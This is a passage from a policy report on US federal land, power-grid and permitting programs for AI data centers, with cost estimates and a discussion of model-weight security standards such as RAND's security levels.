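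Portsmouth, another former uranium plant, was among the 16 candidates but not the four finalists. The department is working there with SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 GW of new generating capacity. SoftBank is also a partner of OpenAI and Oracle in Stargate. Officials announced the project in March 2026 and expected construction to begin within the year (Newsday, 2026).

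These projects are large enough for frontier training, but they will take years to build. In spring 2025 the Department of Energy hoped to have data centers operating on its land by the end of 2027. It now expects construction at Paducah, Kentucky, to finish in 2031, according to *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), while Brookfield and its partners give 2032. Parts of the campus may open earlier, but a company that needs computing capacity next year can't get it from an undeveloped site, whatever security terms it accepts.

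The department did speed up one step. In May 2026, it issued a categorical exclusion for leasing about 785 acres at Paducah, listed as *CX-270971* (2026). The exclusion covers the transfer of the land, but the data center and gas plants would still need other approvals, and the power contract needs the consent of Kentucky's utility regulator. The department did this almost three months before it announced the partners, so it gave up the chance to offer the exclusion as a reward for good security.

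### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Savannah River and Paducah announcements both refer to President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a set of promises meant to keep data centers from raising other people's electricity bills. The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* lists five things that technology companies have to do:

- Build, bring or buy new power supplies to meet their demand.
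- Pay for all the power lines and other delivery equipment they need.
- Negotiate electricity rates separate from those of other customers.
- Invest in local jobs and training.
- Work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable.

The second and third promises matter because utilities normally spread the cost of a new line over many customers. If a utility builds a line for one data center, households can end up paying for equipment they don't need, and they may keep paying if the data center closes early. A separate rate lets the utility charge those costs to the company that caused them.

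Biden's order would also have made companies on federal land pay for transmission and bring new power. The pledge doesn't require the new power to be clean, so gas can supply Paducah.

The companies at Paducah go further and promise a surplus that would lower local energy costs. They describe up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation for a 1.8 GW campus, but 2.6 GW of that is batteries, which only store electricity. The gas plants would generate the other 2 GW, leaving about 200 MW if the campus drew its full 1.8 GW. There may still be a benefit, because data centers rarely run at their maximum and the batteries could help the grid when demand is high, but it would be much smaller than the 4.6 GW figure suggests.

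The pledge is not law, so a company could break it without paying a fine, but much of it can become binding through ordinary contracts and regulation. At Paducah, for example, the state regulator can examine the power agreement before anyone buys electricity under it. There is no equivalent review for the security of model weights. If a company promised to protect its models but the lease left the promise out, no state commission would be in a position to notice.

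### What the security clauses protect

Savannah River has the most detailed security terms. A bidder must be an American organization with majority American ownership and must pass a review for foreign influence, according to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a summary of the bidding documents by a service that tracks government contracts. Workers need badges to enter the site but don't need security clearances to work inside the company's own facility, which the NNSA expects to be used mostly for commercial AI work.

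These rules suit the host because Savannah River handles material for nuclear weapons, and the NNSA doesn't want a foreign company to gain a foothold there through a data center. The badge system also keeps strangers off the property, which gives the tenant some physical protection for free. But it doesn't stop an attacker who comes in over the network or an employee with a valid badge who copies the weights.

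On its form, the NNSA also asked bidders for the type and capacity of the power plants they had built, how they had financed them, and their record on workplace injuries. An agency choosing a company to house frontier models might also ask whether outside hackers had tested the bidder's data centers, and how quickly the bidder had fixed the flaws they found.

Oak Ridge's eligibility rules are similar. Sweetspot lists majority American ownership, a bar on what the department calls "Entities of Concern," and disclosure of foreign connections. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) came with a draft lease for one of the two plots, so companies could study its terms before deciding whether to bid. Biden's applicants would have had to bid before seeing the security standard. A host agency that wanted to require weight security could avoid that problem by attaching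 the standard to the draft lease.

Paducah's terms allow foreign ownership under supervision. According to Sweetspot's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*, the department will review the security of any lease that involves a foreign owner, and a leaseholder needs the department's written consent before transferring rights to a company under foreign influence. This could matter for Brookfield, which began as a Canadian company and still has close ties to Canada.

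The consent rule is closer than the others to what a security bargain could use. It gives the department a say after the lease is signed, when someone new gets rights to the site. A broader version could require consent before any tenant brought in a frontier model, and officials could ask about the tenant's security before agreeing. The current rule would not prompt questions about an American AI company with poor security.

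Investor screening is the security term from Biden's order that has most clearly survived. It helps protect against theft, since a hostile owner might demand access to the computers or put its own people on the staff. It is also among the easiest terms for an American company to accept, because the company only has to show who owns it. The ownership rules don't require harder measures, such as isolating the machines that hold the weights and restricting who can use them, which would change how the company's researchers work every day.

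### Leases on military bases

In late November 2026 the Army offered land at nine installations: Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Tooele Army Depot in Utah and Sierra Army Depot in California. The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and companies have until January 18, 2027, to submit proposals, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026).

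The Army would prefer a data center and a power plant together, but it would also accept a power plant alone. It wrote in its solicitation that "proposals for a data center-only will not be considered" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Only the power plant is therefore required, although newspapers have mostly covered the offer as a data center program.

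If the public grid fails, the company must restore power within an hour and keep it going for at least 14 days. *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) explains that this power must supply the base as well as the company's own computers. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to run for at least three months without outside supplies, so a private plant would help a commander meet a target that the Army would otherwise have to pay to meet itself. The Army also wants companies to avoid drawing on aquifers and to look first at sources such as reused industrial water.

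This condition is demanding because a company has to build a plant large enough for both the base and the data center, store or secure two weeks of fuel, and accept that soldiers may get power first during a blackout. The Army evidently believes that companies will agree to this to get a site. That confidence is harder to reconcile with its objection to the House's ban on certain foreign-made components, which it feared would drive away investors. The Army may see the two requirements differently because it benefits directly from backup power, while it regards the ban as a burden that Congress wants to impose on its tenants.

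The Air Force had offered land on five bases a year earlier. In *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, the Air Force Test Center explains that the data centers would mainly support commercial use, and that the service neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own. An Air Force unit that wanted computing capacity would negotiate a separate agreement. Bidders also had to plan for the effect of their energy and water use on the base and nearby communities.

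The separate agreement matters for weight security because the requirements that Congress ordered in section 1513 of the 2026 defense law apply to companies that supply or host AI for the Defense Department. A company that only rents land from the Air Force does neither, so it could train a frontier model on a military base and have to protect that model less than a contractor that sells the department a chatbot has to protect its own.

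Guards at the gate should still make a physical break-in harder, but like the badges at Savannah River, they can't stop a theft over the network.

The general law on leasing military property requires a tenant to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. A company can therefore argue that it has already paid for the land and shouldn't have to take on security obligations as well. But market rent doesn't necessarily cover faster permitting or a site where the county can't refuse permission.

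### Public land in Nevada

The Interior Department moved faster on its first project and asked for less in return. On June 26, 2026, its Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on 88.5 acres outside Boulder City, Nevada. Center for Western Priorities' *Data center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), a critical account by a conservation group, describes it as the first AI data center directly on public land and puts its capacity at 167 MW. That qualifies it for the faster treatment in Trump's July 2025 order but is less than a seventh of New Carlisle's peak.

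The bureau saved time by reusing an earlier approval. In 2023 it had granted a right-of-way on the same land for the second phase of the Townsite solar farm. The Wildlife Society reports that the bureau transferred this approval to the data center without a new NEPA review or public comment period, on the grounds that the two projects and their effects were "substantially the same." Boulder City's communications director, Lisa LaPlante, disagreed. Heatmap, an energy news site, reports that the city had previously rejected the data center and that the project would draw on the existing electricity supply.

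A solar farm and a data center may well disturb the same 88.5 acres of desert, but once built, the solar farm produces electricity while the data center uses about as much as 75,000 homes. If opponents sue and a judge agrees with the city, the shortcut could add more time than it saved.

The Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* presents the public benefit as support for innovation, advanced technology and economic growth. The government hopes the project will bring these benefits, but the company is not obliged to deliver any of them. Unlike the Army or the Energy Department, the bureau did not even make new power generation a condition of getting the site, so Townsite shows that an agency can move very quickly while asking for very little in return.

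### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, offer data centers help with planning permission and grid connections. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and ministers looked for more sites that could have at least 500 MW by 2030. In November 2025 they added electricity discounts for zones in places such as Scotland, where the grid often has wind power it can't send south. In return, the government wanted private investment, jobs and a credible plan to build. It does not require data centers to secure model weights as a condition of the help. Ministers addressed security separately that November in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which proposed general duties for larger data centers whether or not they are in a zone.

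In April 2025, the European Commission promised a Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Projects that met requirements on innovation and on energy and water efficiency would get simpler permits. The Commission also wanted highly secure European cloud services for the most critical uses, but its outline did not require companies to protect model weights to get a faster permit. Like the American approach, it reserved strong security for sensitive customers and left the security of commercial training to the companies. CFG's proposal would have gone further by setting tiers of protection in every zone.

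| Program | What the government gives | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, Idaho | Leases within about 44,000 acres | New generation; rent, mainly in cash; all project costs | Applications closed in November 2025 |
| Energy Department, Oak Ridge | Leases on two plots, 245 acres in all | New generation; majority US ownership; disclosure of foreign ties | Turning down proposals for now |
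| Energy Department, Savannah River | A lease of about 450 acres for up to 50 years | New generation; rent; a bond for dismantling; ownership review and badges | Negotiating with Amentum since July 2026 |
| Energy Department, Paducah | Land with existing power lines and water supply | New generation with a surplus for the grid; review of foreign owners | Partners chosen in July 2026 |
| Energy Department, Portsmouth | Land at a former uranium plant | 10 GW of new generation, with excess power for the grid | Announced in March 2026 |
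| Army | Land at nine installations for 25 years | New generation; 14 days of backup power for the base; care with water | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |
| Air Force | Land on five bases | Rent; plans to limit effects on energy and water | Offered in October 2025 |
| Interior Department, Townsite | 88.5 acres and reuse of a 2023 solar approval | No new power supply | Approved in June 2026 |
| Britain, AI Growth Zones | Help with planning and grid connections; some electricity discounts | Investment, jobs and a credible plan to build | Running since 2025 |
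| EU, Cloud and AI Development Act | Simpler permits | Efficient use of energy and water; innovation | Outlined in April 2025 |

### Why power and bills come first

The simplest reason is that each host agency bargains for what it needs. A base commander needs electricity during a blackout. The Energy Department's cleanup office, which ran the Oak Ridge and Paducah solicitations, needs a use for contaminated land that has cost the government money for decades. Neither would be directly harmed if someone stole an AI company's model, and no one from the intelligence agencies or CAISI has to sign the lease.

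Public opposition also shapes what governments ask for. In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll, which Cook cites, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. Opposition had risen sharply over about four months and was highest among people under 30. The two counties around Oak Ridge are putting two-year moratoriums on data centers into effect, although these don't bind the city of Oak Ridge. An official who wants to get a project built under these conditions will spend most of the negotiation on the neighbors' objections.

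The Paducah site has been on the federal list of the most polluted places in the country since 1994. Erica Moore, who helped start a residents' group called Protect McCracken County, wants an independent environmental study of the data center and the nuclear fuel projects planned nearby, according to Niemeyer (2026), in *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah’s former nuclear plant*. Paducah's mayor, George Bray, supports the data center. He thought such a study was unlikely, partly because the federal government controls the site, but he expected local regulation to protect residents.

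The project's published answers to residents cover electricity rates, noise, jobs and water. The project promises that the data center and gas plants together would use less than 5 million gallons of water a day, while the old uranium plant was designed to use 30 million. The answers don't cover what would happen if someone stole a model from the site, and there is no sign that residents have asked. Residents would see higher electricity rates on their monthly bills, but the harm from a stolen model would be spread across the whole country and might never be traced to the Kentucky site.

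A company will concede only so much, so these local demands compete with security requirements. An independent study would take months, and a noise barrier or a closed cooling system costs money. A company that has agreed to these may refuse the next request, even if it is reasonable. Residents also have a fair claim to have their demands met first, because they put up with the drawbacks of living beside the project and most will never own shares in it.

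But the competition is less direct than it looks, for two reasons. The company often wants new generation, the largest demand on the list, anyway, so the agency's real gain is the surplus power and backup service. The obligations also fall on different companies. At Paducah, NextEra would build the power plants and Brookfield the data center, while the cost of protecting model weights would fall largely on the AI companies that rent the space. Brookfield might object that strict rules would scare off tenants, but it couldn't say that it had already spent its security money on power plants.

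Local opposition may even give the federal government more bargaining power. When counties refuse data centers, land that they don't control becomes more valuable. Boulder City turned down the Townsite data center, and the Bureau of Land Management approved it. A company that has lost a few local votes should be willing to accept more conditions for a federal site than it would have been two years ago. This is uncomfortable, because the government would be using companies' desire to bypass local residents as leverage, and AI Now's complaint about accountability would apply in full. But if agencies are going to offer companies that advantage, they could at least secure a public benefit that a private landowner would not have asked for.

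Governments' leverage depends on demand for the land, and the signs are mixed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle all attended the Savannah River information day in December 2025, and the Energy Department is turning bidders away at Oak Ridge. But attending an information day doesn't commit a company to anything, and the firms chosen at Savannah River and Paducah were a contractor and an investor that will need to find AI companies as customers. If those customers have other places to go, the host agency has less leverage than you would expect from the number of proposals it received.

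The Department of Energy and the Army could still add a security schedule to their leases before signing them. As of the latest announcements, Amentum had no final lease at Savannah River, and the Army won't have all its proposals until January 18. After signing, either agency would need the tenant's agreement to change the terms, and an Army lease signed in 2027 would run until 2052.

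## Is faster power worth more than the security would cost?

A company comes out ahead if the time it gains is worth more than the security it has to pay for. For a 1 GW site, the condition is:

**m × Δt > s + q × T**

- *m* is the operating margin from running the site for a year: revenue minus the yearly cost of the chips, buildings and electricity.
- *Δt* is the number of years the company saves, compared with the best site it could get without the condition.
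- *s* is the added capital cost of security.
- *q* is the added cost per year, including any slowdown in the company's research.
- *T* is the number of years the condition applies.

*s* and *q* should exclude security that the company would have bought anyway. *Δt* depends as much on the company's other options as on the government's offer. If a company can open on private land in three years, a federal site that also takes three years saves it no time, even if the permits arrive quickly.

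### The cost of running a gigawatt

The Institute for Progress based its early-2025 figures on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Building a data center cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over the chip's four-year life. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The institute assumed that chips average 80 percent of that and that cooling and other overheads add a quarter, which brings the average back to 700 watts. One gigawatt would therefore power about 1.4 million chips. The capital would cost $16 billion a year and the electricity about $0.8 billion.

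The $16 billion is probably too high, because 700 watts covers the chip but not the processors, memory and network equipment around it. Epoch AI has modeled the full yearly cost, including electricity and staff. An earlier version of its model, for H100 servers, gave $10.8 billion per gigawatt, and the current one, for NVIDIA's later GB200 systems, gives $8.5 billion. The estimate is about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

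Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, a server maker, put the capital cost of a 1 GW site using NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion. That includes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Electricity would cost $1.3 billion a year, and the hardware would lose about six times that much in value each year. If the remaining $15 billion or so pays for buildings and electrical equipment that last 15 years, electricity and depreciation together come to about $10 billion a year. Epoch AI separately estimates a similar capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

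### Why that isn't the cost of waiting

If a company hasn't bought its chips yet, a year's delay costs it the profit it would have made in that time, not the $10 billion yearly cost of the chips. It keeps that money and can buy better chips next year.

A power delay hurts a company more if its chips are already sitting in a warehouse. The chips age whether or not they have power, so the company loses all the revenue they would have earned during the delay and saves little except the electricity bill. It loses much less if it can send the chips to another site with spare power.

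So *m* depends on revenue, and published revenue figures vary widely. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, an article in the financial newsletter AI After Hours, divides each company's annualized revenue in April 2026 by its computing capacity in 2025. This gives $21.4 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and about $12.6 billion per gigawatt for OpenAI ($24 billion over 1.9 GW). Both are likely overestimates, because the companies had probably added capacity by April. Anthropic's capacity figure is also an estimate by OpenAI, a rival.

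In a podcast that the investor Tunguz quotes, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher revenue figure, saying that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, while computing capacity cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. Patel was describing capacity that serves customers, whereas a cluster that trains the next model earns nothing until that model is on sale.

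Subtracting $10 billion of yearly costs from these three revenue figures gives low, middle and high values for *m*. The table shows how much different amounts of time saved would be worth to the company. The company should turn down the deal if the total cost of security reaches the value of the time saved.

| Time saved on a 1 GW site | Low (*m* = $2.6 billion) | Middle (*m* = $11.4 billion) | High (*m* = $40 billion) |
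|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Six months | $1.3 billion | $5.7 billion | $20 billion |
| One year | $2.6 billion | $11.4 billion | $40 billion |
| Two years | $5.2 billion | $22.8 billion | $80 billion |

In the middle case, a company would pay double for a whole year's electricity to open six weeks sooner. In the low case, the margin disappears if computing costs $13 billion per gigawatt, which is within Patel's range. Margins also change quickly. Tunguz reports that Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2024, then reached a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent in 2025. On the 2024 numbers, an extra gigawatt would only have brought losses forward. Anthropic might still have wanted one to train a better model before its competitors did, a kind of benefit that *m* leaves out.

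The figure in the table is also based on the assumption that profits lost to a year's delay are never recovered. A late data center might earn the same profits a year later. Suppose the site makes $11.4 billion a year for five years and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year. Postponing all of it by a year then costs about $4 billion, roughly a third of the figure in the table. The actual loss is probably between the two. Margins are high while computing capacity is scarce, so a site that opens late may miss its most profitable year, and some customers will have signed with a competitor by then.

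### When would a company walk away?

The security costs in this example are assumptions, chosen to see which of them matters most. Suppose protecting the model weights against state hackers adds 5 percent to the site's capital cost, or about $2.4 billion. Guards, monitoring, staff vetting and regular red-team tests cost another $250 million a year. The restrictions also slow the company's work, reducing the site's revenue by 5 percent, and the security condition lasts five years.

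In the middle case, the total cost is about $9 billion, more than half from the slowdown. The government would have to save the company a little over nine months to make the deal worthwhile. In the high case, saving five months would be enough. In the low case, the government would have to save it more than two and a half years, which is longer than the median environmental impact statement takes.

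The result depends heavily on how much the security measures slow the company. If they didn't slow it at all, power would need to arrive only about four months sooner to cover the cost of security in the middle case. Each percentage point of lost revenue adds roughly another month. The government would therefore do better to look for protections that barely disrupt researchers than for cheaper fences and locks. For example, clearing new employees in two weeks instead of six months could be worth more to the company than a cheaper building.

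The time savings needed also depend on how long the company must meet the security terms. If the same terms lasted for the 25 years of an Army lease, the company would need to get power about three years sooner to break even in the middle case, or about 15 months sooner if it discounts later costs at 10 percent. Few companies can predict what their security will cost in 2050, so they may demand greater time savings to cover the risk.

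The calculation is different for a data-center developer that rents the site out. If its costs are $10 billion a year and a tenant pays $15 billion, the top of Patel's range, the developer keeps $5 billion, while the tenant keeps whatever the models earn above the rent. The developer may sign the lease, but the tenant would bear most of the slowdown. Both have to end up better off, so they would need to share the gain through the rent.

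### Which delays can the government remove?

A data center needs several things before it can open, and the developer can wait for many of them at the same time. If the permit takes two years and the gas turbines take four, a faster permit saves no time. *Δt* grows only when the government shortens the longest wait.

| Cause of delay | How long it can take | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | A median of 2.2 years for a full statement | Federal agencies |
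| Federal lease | Almost ten months at Savannah River just to pick a preferred bidder | The host agency |
| Air pollution permit | Varies by state and size of plant | Mostly state and local agencies, under federal rules |
| Grid study | About two years in PJM's region | The grid operator, with federal approval |
| New transmission line | An average of ten years | Utilities, states, landowners and sometimes federal agencies |
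| Gas turbines and transformers | Several years | Manufacturers |
| Local zoning approval | Varies; some counties refuse | Local governments, except on some federal land |

The government has the most control over the delays in the top two rows, but those arise mainly on federal land. Transmission is much harder to speed up. The Institute for Progress reports that construction of new lines fell from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500 miles a year by early 2025, and that some lines take more than 20 years. A federal site beside a line with spare capacity could save a company far more time than any fast-tracked permit, but the supply of such sites is limited.

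A turbine backlog can delay a project even after it has got past the grid queue. Advanced Power Services had a place in a fast-track review for a $2 billion gas plant, then had to ask for a waiver because of the backlog, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*. PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, objected that a waiver would be unfair to other developers. The government can do little about a factory's backlog apart from issuing priority orders under the Defense Production Act.

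This makes the current federal land programs a weaker incentive. The Army and the Energy Department want companies to bring new power plants, so a company that takes a federal site still has to wait for turbines. At Paducah, where construction should finish in 2031 or 2032, *Δt* could even be negative for a company with a private site that will be ready in 2029.

### New rules for connecting large users

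Federal regulators could make a bigger difference by shortening the queue for grid connections. In October 2025 the Energy Department told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large electricity users, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). FERC chose to issue orders to six regional grid operators in June 2026 rather than write a single national rule. FERC says the orders cover faster studies, fair sharing of transmission costs, data centers with their own power plants, new services for users who can cut their consumption, and joint studies of large users and the plants that will supply them.

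Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders themselves did not change any operator's terms. FERC gave the operators 60 days to respond, then extended the deadline to November. All six filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to the investor newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026).

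PJM made the boldest promise on speed. Its new process would study power plants and large users together and cut the expected time from two years to one, according to the operator's own account, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). A data center could also get interim service while the necessary grid upgrades were being built. PJM wants a decision from FERC within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

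The conditions on the faster services concern electricity rather than security. Gayed writes that customers would have to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction from PJM. A customer would lose the service for 120 days after one failure and permanently after a second. In the Midwest, the grid operator MISO wants a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee, and customers would have to pay for grid upgrades even if they never built the data center.

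Those penalties are relevant to a security bargain because they give PJM leverage over a data center even after it opens. In the middle case, a 1 GW site with no other power supply would lose more than $6 billion of revenue during a 120-day suspension, well over twice the assumed capital cost of its security.

Using grid access to enforce weight security would be legally difficult, however. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. It said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC would probably be even less willing to let an operator treat customers differently based on how a data center's tenant stores model weights, which, unlike bringing new generation, has nothing to do with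 the grid.

How much time the new process would save is also uncertain. Miller (2026), writing for a group of corporate electricity buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, says PJM's proposal would slow the connection of both power plants and customers. PJM can shorten its own study, but it can't add power plants itself. Power Magazine reports that PJM's auction to pay plants to be available in 2028 and 2029 fell 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliability. The previous auction fell short by 6,623 MW. A data center could be approved for connection a year sooner and still have to cut its power use whenever supplies were tight.

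PJM has a separate fast track for power plants, which FERC approved in June 2026. It takes up to ten applications a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can be running within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Officials could ration this kind of help because there are so few places. PJM rations it by size and readiness, which makes sense because its job is to keep the grid reliable.

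### Starting construction before the air permit

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed another speedup for everyone. Gas plants and large backup generators need air permits, and under the existing rules a company can do little more than minor clearing and grading before it has one. The EPA's 2026 proposal would let companies waiting for a permit install pipes, wiring, cement pads and other parts that don't pollute, according to Deceleration's *Data Centers Could Start Construction Before Receiving Air Permits*. They could also excavate the land and bring in water and electricity. The agency took comments until June 29, 2026.

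The review would take as long as before, but construction could happen at the same time. If preparing the site takes six months and the permit takes a year, a company could save up to six months. It would save nothing if it was going to spend those months waiting for turbines anyway.

Virginia did something similar in January 2026 for the smaller permits that cover backup generators. Before it has the permit, a company there can start constructing the building for its computers, provided the generators go elsewhere, but it can't lay the generators' foundations.

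Keri Powell of the Southern Environmental Law Center warns that a gas plant could be nearly complete before regulators decided whether to allow it. By then the company would have spent so much that a local agency would face heavy pressure to approve the project. A security bargain would have the same problem. An official who examines a company's defenses after it has spent $1 billion on construction will find it hard to refuse final approval. The security review should therefore come before major construction.

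Because the change would also apply on private land, it would shorten the company's alternative as well as the federal route.

### The company's other options

The most obvious alternative to federal land is private land, which the company can own outright but which may face local opposition. If the nearest suitable private site is in a county with a two-year moratorium, a federal site could save the full two years, as long as power there is ready in time.

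Developers who want to avoid the grid queue usually generate power from gas on site. The Institute for Progress describes developers in Oregon who wanted to turn a closed tile factory into a data center, and decided to build their own power source after learning that the local power company would need a long study first. At the gigawatt scale, using on-site gas mostly means waiting for turbines instead of the grid. But a company that has already ordered turbines needs the government's help much less, and it can use them at any site with a gas pipeline.

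When President Trump released the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he told technology leaders that "every company will be given the right to build their own power plant," as quoted in Bisnow's *Trump's AI Plan*. He also said the administration was looking to get regulations "out of your way." The Data Center Coalition was pleased that the plan included many of its recommendations. A company can use this help and turn down any later offer that comes with security conditions.

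Building abroad can also save time. In early 2025 the institute expected data center power use in the United Arab Emirates to triple between 2022 and 2026. However, the US government has some control over this option because it can attach security terms to exports of advanced chips. If a site in Abu Dhabi came with the same security obligations as one in Kentucky, a company could not avoid them by building there.

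Suppose the company in the example can choose between a federal site that already has a grid connection and an otherwise equal private site, its best, that has to go through PJM's two-year study. Two years are worth about $23 billion in the middle case, so the company should accept the assumed $9 billion of security. If FERC approves PJM's plan and the study takes one year, the federal site's head start is worth $11.4 billion, and the deal is still narrowly worthwhile. If the company then finds turbines that would let it open the private site six months after the federal one, the head start is worth only $5.7 billion, and the company should refuse the deal.

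The company would also allow for the chance that the government fails to deliver. A 50 percent chance of saving a year is worth no more than saving six months for certain, and the company would pay the same for security either way. The Institute for Progress notes that energy investors demand higher returns when they can't quantify a project's risks. An agency that promised to save less time, but agreed to lighten the company's security obligations if it missed its date, might therefore get more security than one that promised to save two years and guaranteed nothing.

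For some companies, getting power even a few months sooner would be worth more than the security would cost. SemiAnalysis argues that Microsoft can earn as much per megawatt from OpenAI's models as OpenAI does, without paying to train them, which gives it a huge incentive to get power quickly. Microsoft would lose little from rules that slow researchers at a training site, because it could use its capacity to serve customers. A company in a close race to train the next model might value speed the most, but it would also lose the most if security slowed its researchers.

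## Is there a security standard that a contract could require?

No finished security standard covers a whole frontier AI data center. Several groups are writing one, and parts of their drafts are specific enough to go into a lease now. Other parts probably won't be ready before federal agencies sign their next leases, so a security clause has to allow for requirements that nobody has written yet.

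### Five kinds of attacker

Most of this work builds on the scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. It estimated how feasible each was for five kinds of attacker. A defense generally belongs to the lowest level of the scale at which the attack it prevents becomes feasible, and each level includes all the defenses from the levels below it.

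| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; several people approve sensitive access; elite outside hackers test the defenses |
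| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing where available; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

RAND's rules on copying model weights get stricter from SL3 to SL5. At SL3, software restricts what an employee can take out. At SL4, the company must assume that a state's hackers know of flaws in that software, so it also needs a physical limit. At SL5, all weights except those in use for customers are kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a thief who gets through one still faces the others.

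An agency couldn't just write "SL4" into a lease. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. Some insisted that a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

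Five of the seven older standards in the Special Compute Zones plan appear in RAND's lists of measures for SL2 to SL4, each as one item among many. None of the seven is among the measures that SL5 adds.

### Where the companies stand

AI companies don't publish their Security Level, so outsiders have to estimate it. Thiergart (2025) guessed in a May talk, *Security*, that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some seemed much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort involving security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists.

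The evidence from 2026 is vaguer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied the five levels to research methods and know-how. RAND wrote that the measures at the lower levels resemble practices that most frontier companies "might already be implementing." *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the taskforce, states that even current best practice falls short of SL5.

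A fair guess for late 2026 is that the leading companies are around SL3, with some SL4 measures in place, though no outside body appears to have published a rating that would confirm this. If the guess is right, requiring SL3 in a lease would cost these companies little, because they have already paid for most of it. It would still give the government the right to check their security, which it doesn't have now.

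The levels also make it possible to offer companies more help in return for more protection. Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain level. This resembles the bargain in the zones plan, but Thiergart's main interest is security.

### Why ordinary standards miss the target

Companies already hire auditors to check them against general security standards, and the simplest clause would require compliance with one of those standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reviews the most widely used ones, including SP 800-53 (NIST's catalog of security measures) and SOC 2 (an auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data). It finds that they work well in the settings they were written for, but that several of their assumptions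 fail in a cluster that trains frontier models.

| Usual assumption | In a training cluster |
|---|---|
| Dangerous traffic enters or leaves the network, so the company can inspect it at the edge | Most traffic runs between chips inside the cluster, with no natural place to inspect it |
| Monitoring software can keep up with the network | The data may move too fast for the usual tools |
| A break-in at one server stays fairly small | The systems that start, update and reset servers can spread it across the whole cluster |
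| Saved copies are just for recovery | A *checkpoint*, saved so that training can restart after a failure, is also a portable copy of the model |
| Buyers can demand better security from suppliers | Few companies make the chips and network equipment, so buyers have little leverage |
| Signals leaking from equipment matter only for classified work | A foreign state may go to the trouble of collecting them |

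A long training run produces many checkpoints, and a thief who takes a late one has nearly the finished model. But the existing standards don't define weights or checkpoints as critical data, so a company could protect its customer records, pass its audit, and still leave checkpoints on a poorly guarded storage system. There is also no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or sabotage of a training run, so a lease that required the company to report "data breaches" might not cover them unless it defined the term.

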